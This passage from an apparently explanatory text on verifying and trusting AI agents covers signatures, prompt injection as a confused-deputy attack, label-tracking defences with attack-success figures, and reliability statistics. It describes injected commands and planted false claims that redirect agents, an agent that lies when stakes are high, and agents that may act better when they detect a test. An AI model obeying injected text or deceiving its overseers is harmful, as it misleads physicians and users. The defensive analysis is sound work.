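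When several agents exchange messages, signatures have a further use, because they prevent one agent from misreporting what another told it. The classic demonstration is *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them may be traitors who send conflicting messages. In the standard version, one general is the commander and gives an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

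- All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant carries out the commander's order.

With three generals and one traitor, no method that uses unsigned messages can guarantee both. Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why by comparing two cases.

| Traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
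|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "He said 'retreat'" |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "He said 'retreat'" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases and so must act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 therefore also attacks when the commander is the traitor. But in that case Lieutenant 2 is loyal, and has received an order to retreat and a report that Lieutenant 1 was ordered to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys the direct order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

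Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals if the messages are unsigned. The same three researchers had published the underlying result for computers two years earlier, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

Signed orders remove the ambiguity because each lieutenant can forward the commander's signed order. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't produce a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 attacks. If the commander is the traitor, he has to sign both orders to cause confusion. Once the lieutenants exchange them, both hold the same contradictory pair and can follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable messages the problem can be solved for any number of generals and traitors.

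In the drug-safety pipeline, the vendor is in the commander's position. Suppose it sends "no" to the agent that fills in the summary table and "yes" to the agent that writes safety alerts. If both answers are signed and the agents compare them, they find the contradiction and can prove the vendor caused it. But if the vendor sends the same wrong "no" to both, they agree on it, which satisfies both conditions of the generals' problem. Neither condition requires the order to be a good one, so a loyal commander could order a disastrous attack and every loyal lieutenant would carry it out.

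### The confused deputy

An honest program can also use its own authority to carry out somebody else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging information. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user chose the billing file for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

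The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and it could. Nobody had impersonated anyone. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it used the company's authority to do what the user had asked. Agent Communications Vault's summary of the note calls the compiler's permission "ambient authority", meaning that it applied to everything the compiler did, no matter who had requested it.

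Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. If the search agent follows a command hidden on an unknown website, the attacker can send the team a "no" with the vendor's signature without having the vendor's private key. The team would have ignored the same "no" if it had come directly from the website.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth doesn't solve this problem, because it confirms only that an agent's token is valid and covers a request. The agent may still have made the request because of an attacker's text. They find a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent or decision that justified it, so an investigator can't later establish whose wishes the agent carried out.

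The receiving agent can make the error worse. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of the protocols that agents use to communicate, examines whether a receiver treats content from elsewhere as a trusted fact, acts on it or stores it for later. If the summary agent copies the "no" into its table without recording the source, one vendor's answer looks to the physician like an established finding.

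Hardy's note is subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a permission for one particular object, which a program passes along with its request. If the user had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of just a file name, the compiler could use that capability to write the debugging information and use its own permission only for the statistics. The user had no right to write to the billing file, so they could not have supplied a capability for it. For text that an agent reads, the closest equivalent is a label that records where the text came from.

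### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels data by origin and keeps the labels attached as a program copies and combines the data. Ordinary software checks the labels before a sensitive step, so the decision to proceed doesn't depend on the language model detecting an attack. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes combining this with authentication. The receiver would verify the source of a message, label the content with that source, and check the label whenever the content could influence a protected operation.

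*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). More detailed labels list everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data combines their lists. The label on an answer based on a journal article and an open web forum would therefore list the journal and all the forum's users. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data.

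FIDES can't trace which inputs influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the labels of everything the model has read. The untrusted label therefore spreads, and reading a single email could block every later payment. To limit this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the text to a tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the text to a separate model that has no tools, and can restrict the reply to a fixed type, such as yes or no.

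CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model reads the data and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in a programming language whose label tracking they had proved sound. Both studies used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and prompt-injection attacks.

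| Agent | Test | Successful attacks, without and with label checks | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Four settings, GPT-4o | 152, then 0 | 84%, then 42% |
| FIDES | Four settings, GPT-4o | 21, then 0 | 61%, then 50% |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240, then 0 of 231 | 67%, then 38% |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 (checks always on) | 75% (checks always on) |

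The percentages for the ordinary agent and FIDES are averages over the four settings. The checks stopped nearly all the attacks but also a good deal of legitimate work. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Randori completes more of these tasks because its planning model can declare in advance that a step may use untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the share of tasks completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%. The banking test has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error on these completion rates are around 20 percentage points or more.

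Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets, so the zeros in the protection figures show that the checks work when the labels are right. In practice, an operator has to label sources without knowing where attacks will come from. In the banking test, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack would normally fail even without labels, because the attack needs a tool that the agent's plan never calls. Label tracking can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text.

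Attackers who know about a defence can also adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks did not raise the success rate against one defence outside the model, which went from 4.2% to 2.6%. Earlier work found that adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 90% against defences inside the model. The new result is preliminary and covers only one defence, but it supports putting the defence in ordinary software rather than in the model.

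### When the label is right and the content is wrong

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking the data's origin couldn't help, because the agent had permission to use that file. Garby and colleagues compare the remaining failures of four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and attribute them to a limit of the method itself. To stop such an attack without banning the file, the agent would have to judge whether the file's contents were plausible.

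FIDES can allow a yes-or-no value from an untrusted source to influence an action because one bit has little room for a malicious command. But in the drug-safety pipeline, that bit is the entire answer to the liver question. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted command could make the separate model return an empty summary. They also don't count an attack as successful if it changes text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets. A planted "no" would be such an attack, so we can learn little from the zeros in the table about how often the summary table would be wrong.

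Labels can still help the team decide what to believe. The team could accept a "no" only if the label shows that the answer is based on the publisher's report and the trial registry, and send everything else to a person. This rule would keep out a "no" from an anonymous web page, whether the page contained a command or a false statement, but it wouldn't catch an agent that misread the publisher's report.

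This works only if the labels stay attached to the information as it passes from the web page through the vendor's agent to the team. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can be lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read, and that treating everything derived from outside data as untrusted could block much useful work. Some newer systems try to trace influence more precisely. For example, Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the particular values an agent passes to a sensitive tool, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

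*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted layer between agents and tools, rather than the agents themselves, signs each label and keeps its own record of which data led to which request. In a test with 24 attack texts, the system reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0%. At first the agents could finish only 67% of legitimate tasks, but this rose to 100% when the system allowed audited exceptions. An ordinary label tracker did equally well inside one organisation's system but failed once a label passed through a compromised agent. The guarantee holds only if every message and tool call goes through the trusted layer. The drug-safety team could require this of its own agents, but it has no such layer inside the vendor's data centre.

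Few people use such labels so far. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. None offered users a way to label data by how much they trusted it, although eight research papers had proposed methods. Wang and colleagues argue that users find it hard to think about data this way. Their count covers features users can see, so it could miss systems that apply labels internally.

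### Evidence attached to the claim

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, addresses a different weakness, which is that the receiver has to take an agent's word for what it did. A separate signing service records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't edit. When the agent claims, for example, that a software test passed, it attaches the relevant records. The receiver then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts it as proven if it rests only on the agent's own report.

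Ghosh tested the Proof-Carrying Messages protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained false claims or other deceptions. Plain A2A, the messaging protocol with the signed agent cards, accepted all 712, while Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 10. In those 10, the agent cited a test that had passed earlier but had begun to fail after a code change. Ghosh designed both Proof-Carrying Messages and the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation.

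The method would help if the search agent claimed to have read a report it had failed to download, provided the team trusted whoever ran the signing service, because a vendor that ran it could falsify the log. But the protocol is designed to prove that something happened and can't prove that something is absent, partly because the sender chooses which records to disclose. The vendor could prove that its agent downloaded the trial report, but the record would look the same whether or not the agent had read the table of adverse events.

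## What reliability means and how to measure it

The vendor's log can't show whether its agent read the table of adverse events, so the drug-safety team has to judge the output by the agent's reliability, meaning how often it is right on a given kind of task under given conditions. A claim that the agent is 96% reliable means little without the task and conditions, such as finding reported liver damage in English-language trial reports that the agent can download in full.

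Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) why this definition fits AI agents badly. An agent can reach a correct answer by an unsafe route, so it's unclear what counts as a failure. It also encounters web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance, and its environment keeps changing. The liver question is easier than most because someone can usually determine the right answer by reading the trial report, and the team can describe the trials it reviews.

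### A good average with a blind spot

Consider only trials that did report liver damage, so that the right answer is always "yes". Suppose 3% of them report it only in a scanned appendix, which the search agent can't read. The agent finds the damage in 99% of the ordinary reports and in none of the scanned ones. Its overall reliability is the average over the kinds of report, weighted by how common each kind is:

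*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ = 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0 ≈ 0.96

This figure is correct for the team's usual work, but it would mislead a physician who relied on the agent's answer about a scanned report. A test on 50 of these trials, drawn at random, could also miss the problem, because there is about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that none of them has a scanned appendix.

The 96% average also stops being accurate when the mix of tasks changes. If the next review covers an older drug and 40% of the reports are scans, *R* falls to 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59, even though the agent hasn't changed. A team can calculate this in advance only if it has measured each kind of report separately, so it is worth testing far more scanned reports than their 3% share would suggest.

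### Consistency, robustness, calibration and honesty

People often use "reliable" for several other properties, and an agent can have some of them without the rest.

| Property | What it means | How the search agent could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Average capability | A high score across many kinds of task | It does well on medical exams but misreads tables of liver enzymes |
| Consistency | The same result when somebody repeats the task | It answers "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday |
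| Robustness | Similar accuracy when the wording or conditions change | It finds "liver damage" but not "hepatic injury" |
| Calibration | Stated confidence that matches the rate of being right | It claims 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time |
| Honesty | Reporting what it actually found | It finds the liver damage and answers "no" |

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the results over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40 scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, although both succeed in 60% of runs.

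Rabanser and colleagues consider the consistent agent far easier to manage, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. That holds only if users can recognise those tasks. Otherwise, the inconsistent agent has an advantage, because asking it a yes-or-no question five times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 68%, while repeating the question doesn't improve the consistent agent's accuracy.

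Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. For calibration, the researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. An agent that claims 96% confidence in every answer and is right 96% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors, because it is the same for the scanned reports as for all the others. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

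None of these measures covers honesty. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a consistent, robust and calibrated agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't share. A misreading and a lie each count as one error in a test, but they call for different predictions about the agent's future errors, because an agent that lies can choose when to be wrong.

### What a track record supports

Suppose the team tests the agent on 50 trials with known findings and it gets 48 right. The observed rate, *p*, is 96%, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or a good deal lower. Wilson's method gives a range for it:

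(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 48 out of 50, the interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. The vendor's published test, with 3 missed findings in 200 trials, is compatible with a miss rate from 0.5% to 4.3%.

An agent with a perfect test record can still make errors. If its error rate is 3%, the probability that it completes 100 tasks without a mistake is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A flawless run of 100 therefore rules out error rates much above 3%, but not lower ones. In general, *n* flawless tasks support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

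Demonstrating high reliability therefore takes many tests. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the Princeton research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering. By the 3/*n* rule, showing even 99.9% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000.

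These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Asking about the same trial 50 times measures only consistency on that trial. Fifty reports from the same manufacturer, with the same table layout, also contain less information than fifty varied ones.

### Recent measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on GAIA's 165 research questions and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' bookings and refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence afterwards. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the current results.

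| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Most agents handled broken tools better than a rewording of the same request. The most accurate agent had one of the two lowest discrimination scores (0.54), so its stated confidence barely helped users identify its wrong answers.

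Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The consistency scores fit this conclusion less well than the discrimination scores do, since the four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent. This is partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency because it failed most tasks on every attempt.

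Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran three models, each with two sets of agent software, ten times on 500 software bugs at each of two randomness settings, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions.

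One model, Devstral-2, fixed 63.5% of bugs on an average attempt. In five attempts at each bug, it fixed 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. If every bug had been equally hard, it would have fixed about 10% of them all five times. Much of its failure rate therefore came from particular bugs, as it does for the search agent with scanned reports. In *ContractBench* (2026), too, eight tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs, while the other 25 gave nearly the same result every time.

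An agent's performance can vary widely on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expenses task and 0.10 on its third. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on 19 office tasks, agents commonly chose the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs. A search agent that behaved this way would query the same database with different search terms, which could change its answer from "yes" to "no".

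Newer models can be very consistent on some work, but that can be a poor guide to how they handle other work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop-computer tasks five times. Three runs scored 91.6% and the others 89.6% and 87.6%. Since each task is worth two points, probably only a few outcomes changed. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), the same model rebuilt electronic circuits from experiments on their pins, and its scores on two attempts at a circuit differed by 15.4 points on average. It passed five of the 18 tasks both times.

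A team comparing two versions of an agent needs to allow for this variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of their benchmark, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. A 2-point improvement that a vendor announces after one run may therefore be due to chance.

### When an old record stops applying

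A new model, an edited instruction, or a new mix of tasks can make an old error rate obsolete. A change in incentives is harder to deal with because it can leave every earlier result intact.

Imagine two vendors with 500 correct answers each. One always reports what its agent finds. The other does the same unless a manufacturer among its clients has more than $10 million at stake, in which case its agent answers "no". If none of the 500 questions involved that much money, both vendors would have produced the same record. Bayes' rule shows how little the team has learned about which kind of vendor it is dealing with:

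P(strategic | record) / P(honest | record) = [P(strategic) / P(honest)] × [P(record | strategic) / P(record | honest)]

The last factor is 1, so the record doesn't change the odds, and another 5,000 routine questions wouldn't either. The strategic vendor also loses little by answering routine questions honestly, and its good record makes the one valuable lie more believable.

An agent could behave better in tests than in real work, without its vendor's knowledge, if the model could tell the two apart. Tests sometimes contain clues that they are tests. Princeton's researchers discovered that the file paths in their GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name, and removed it. The name could easily have led an agent to recognise the test and behave better, though the discovery doesn't show that any agent did.

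Test questions about valuable drugs, worded like ordinary requests, would give the team some evidence of how the agent behaves when the stakes are high. The team could also have a person check every high-stakes answer, even if the agent has a good record.

### Four sources of evidence

A receiver can test the agent itself, keep a log of its past results, rely on an outside examiner or consult other users' ratings.

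| Source | What it offers the team | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own test questions | An error rate on its own kind of trial, for the version now answering | Somebody has to establish the right answers first |
| Logged past outcomes | Results from real work | Most wrong "no"s never come to light |
| A certificate from an outside examiner | Test results that each customer doesn't have to reproduce | It covers one version on one kind of task |
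| Reputation scores from other agents | A first impression of an unknown vendor | The raters may be mistaken, biased or fake |

You can measure a model's reliability with your own test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts a method for assessing human experts. Language models were given exam questions with known answers and asked for a probability for each option. A model's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.1, a hesitant 0.3 scores −1.2, and a confident mistake that leaves the right answer only 0.01 scores −4.6.

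Zheng and Zhang used these scores to decide how much each of seven models should count in a joint answer. Separate scores for each subject gave 94.3% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for a single overall score. On a harder exam, the figures were 87.8% and 87.0%. The gains are small, but they support measuring reliability separately for each kind of task. The drug-safety team could score its own test questions this way if it asked the agent for a probability as well as a "no".

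A log of an agent's real work is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Suppose the agent has answered 1,000 questions, 200 with "yes" and 800 with "no", and physicians check only the "yes" answers. The log will include every false alarm but no missed findings, so it will omit the agent's most dangerous errors. Physicians could correct this by reading the full reports behind a random 100 of the "no" answers. If all 100 were right, up to about 3% of the 800, or 24 answers, could still be wrong.

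*Certificates.* Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it works unsupervised, as aviation authorities do for aircraft systems. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish such a rate, because by the 3/*n* rule the tests would have to run for three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation standards therefore also regulate how manufacturers develop their systems and require them to state the operating conditions. A certificate for the search agent should likewise state the version tested, the kind of trial, the number of tests and an expiry date.

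Outside examiners make mistakes too. Princeton's researchers found that agents in their GAIA tests had access to a file with the answers, and that many had looked up published copies online. An error in the consistency formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero until four readers reported it. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The group published and corrected these problems, which a vendor's paid examiner might be slower to do. The group's scores apply to models running in its own software, not to a vendor's complete agent.

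### Combining ratings with EigenTrust

A reputation system collects ratings from many parties, so it needs a way to determine whose ratings to believe. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from parties with good reputations.

1. **Count.** Agent *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent *j* from its satisfactory ones to get *s*ᵢⱼ.
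2. **Normalise.** The method sets negative totals to zero and divides by the rater's sum, so *c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0). Every rater thus hands out one unit of trust in all, and can't gain influence by submitting more ratings.
3. **Weight by reputation.** Each agent's score becomes the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it: *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ. The method repeats this until the scores settle.
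4. **Return some trust to known parties.** In each round, a fraction *a* of the trust goes to agents chosen in advance, so *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is agent *j*'s share of that advance trust.

In an example with four agents, only A is trusted in advance. A has had eight good dealings with B and two with C, and B has dealt only with A. C and D are partners. If C and D rate nobody, the method treats them as trusting A. If they collude, they rate only each other. The scores below use *a* = 0.2.

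| Agent | C and D rate nobody | C and D rate only each other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| D | 0 | 0.15 |

Collusion raises the partners' combined score from 0.09 to 0.33, and D gains a reputation even though it has dealt only with C. Without step 4, A would keep passing trust to C, none would come back, and C and D would end up with all of it. The colluders need only a few honest good ratings to start with, which C could earn by answering easy questions well. C could also create any number of partners by using fake identities.

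Trusting some agents in advance limits the damage, but somebody has to choose those agents, so the method still relies on an authority. The scores also measure agents' standing relative to each other, so B's 0.26 isn't an error rate. And because step 2 discards negative totals, a rater gives the same zero to an agent that has cheated it as to one it has never dealt with.

### Ratings on a public registry

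ERC-8004, the blockchain protocol whose ratings showed widespread signs of fake reviewers, leaves this kind of weighting to outside services. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of agents' work. The registry of independent checks would be the closest to certification, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks by 13 May 2026.

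The first two had 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 ratings by then. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed at least one service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study in which the useful evidence was similarly concentrated in a small group of agents.

The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were genuine. The protocol doesn't fix a scale, so some reviewers rate out of 5, some rate out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Its built-in summary is a plain average, which a single extreme value can move anywhere. To change the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ*, an attacker submits one rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. A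 cap of 100 on ratings would prevent this, but one additional top rating would still lift the median agent's average above 90.

Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each of the three blockchains Xiong and colleagues examined, at least 98.7% had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Written reviews would add another risk, because the agent reading them is a language model and could be misled by false claims in them. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) put a false claim about a competitor into a software publisher's description of its own product. The agent choosing between the two products was misled in all 72 cases, and in 69 of 72 when the description had a valid signature. Thirteen other agents were misled about half the time on average, with large differences between models. Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker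 is entitled to make claims about the subject. For a review, a reasonable test would be whether the reviewer had bought anything from the agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend something similar, with each rating tied to a payment or a verified task. They also recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. These changes would make ratings harder to fake, but they wouldn't make reviewers better informed. A customer who paid the search agent, got a wrong "no" about liver damage, and never opened the trial report would probably still give the agent the highest rating.

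## Combining reports from fallible agents

A team that knows how often each of several agents is right can ask them all the same question, but it needs a rule for combining answers that disagree. Suppose the drug-safety team asks three search agents whether the trial reported liver damage. Agent A, which answered 90% of the team's test questions correctly, answers "no". Agents B and C, which each answered 70% correctly, answer "yes". A majority vote would put "yes" in the summary table, even though A's answer is stronger evidence than theirs combined.

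### Weighing answers by accuracy

To keep the calculation simple, assume that liver findings are as likely as not before anyone answers, that each agent is equally accurate on trials with and without them, and that the agents err independently. An agent with accuracy *p* answers "no" with probability *p* if "no" is true, and with probability 1 − *p* if it is false. By Bayes' rule, its "no" therefore multiplies the odds of "no" by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its "yes" divides them by the same number. For the three agents,

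odds of "no" = 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.65,

which is a probability of 1.65/2.65, or about 62%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each agent in effect casts a vote with the weight

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

An agent that guesses at random has a weight of zero. One that is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". In the example, the total for "no" is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50, which again gives odds of e^0.50 ≈ 1.65.

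*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other rule does better on average if the agents err independently and the receiver knows their accuracies. For questions with *K* possible answers, the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

The weighted vote also beats the best single agent, unless that agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. A's weight of 2.20 is more than the 0.85 + 0.85 of B and C, so the team's conclusion will always match A's answer. B and C's answers still affect how confident the team should be. If A says "no", the chance of "no" is 98% when B and C also say "no" and 62% when they both say "yes".

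The team can easily drop the assumption of even odds. If 80% of trials have no liver findings, the team adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the total for "no", and the probability rises from 62% to about 87%. If an agent's error rates differ for "yes" and "no", each answer needs its own weight rather than one based on overall accuracy. Suppose an agent finds 90% of real liver findings and reports a false one in 2% of clean trials. Its "yes" multiplies the odds of a finding by 0.90/0.02 = 45, while its "no" multiplies the odds of a clean trial by only 0.98/0.10 = 9.8.

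### When agents make the same mistakes

The assumption that the agents err independently is harder to drop. If B and C always err together, perhaps because their vendors resell the same model, the second "yes" adds no evidence. The odds of "no" are then 9 × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.86, and the probability is about 79% instead of 62%.

Partial overlap gives a result in between. If B's and C's errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability 0.3² + 0.21*ρ* and both are right with probability 0.7² + 0.21*ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.56, the chance of "no" is about 75%, so two agents that share this many errors are only slightly more informative than one.

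That value of *ρ* comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked recent models to choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with reference answers. On 400 pairs of replies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

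Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for a common developer. Although neither company had announced any connection between them, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases where both erred, so a team that bought answers from both would have gained little extra evidence from the second.

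The overlap varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations between models of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 on 500 calculation problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The comparison with humans is rough because the human range comes from other research that used different questions.

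A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent agents. For *n* agents with an average error correlation *ρ*,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of independent agents, *n*ₑ, never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many agents the team adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The first five alone were worth almost 2. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time.

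Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Questions about liver findings usually have a clearer answer, so 2.2 may be too pessimistic for them.

### What shared errors do to voting

In several recent tests, majority votes only matched the best member of the panel or did worse. The table includes *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. It also includes the panel of seven models that Zheng and Zhang tested with seed questions (test questions with known answers).

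| Panel | Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Manrique and colleagues | Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 9 models, Kohli | Relations between sentences, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 9 models, Kohli | The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| 7 models, Zheng and Zhang | Hard exam questions | 84.2% | 88.0% |

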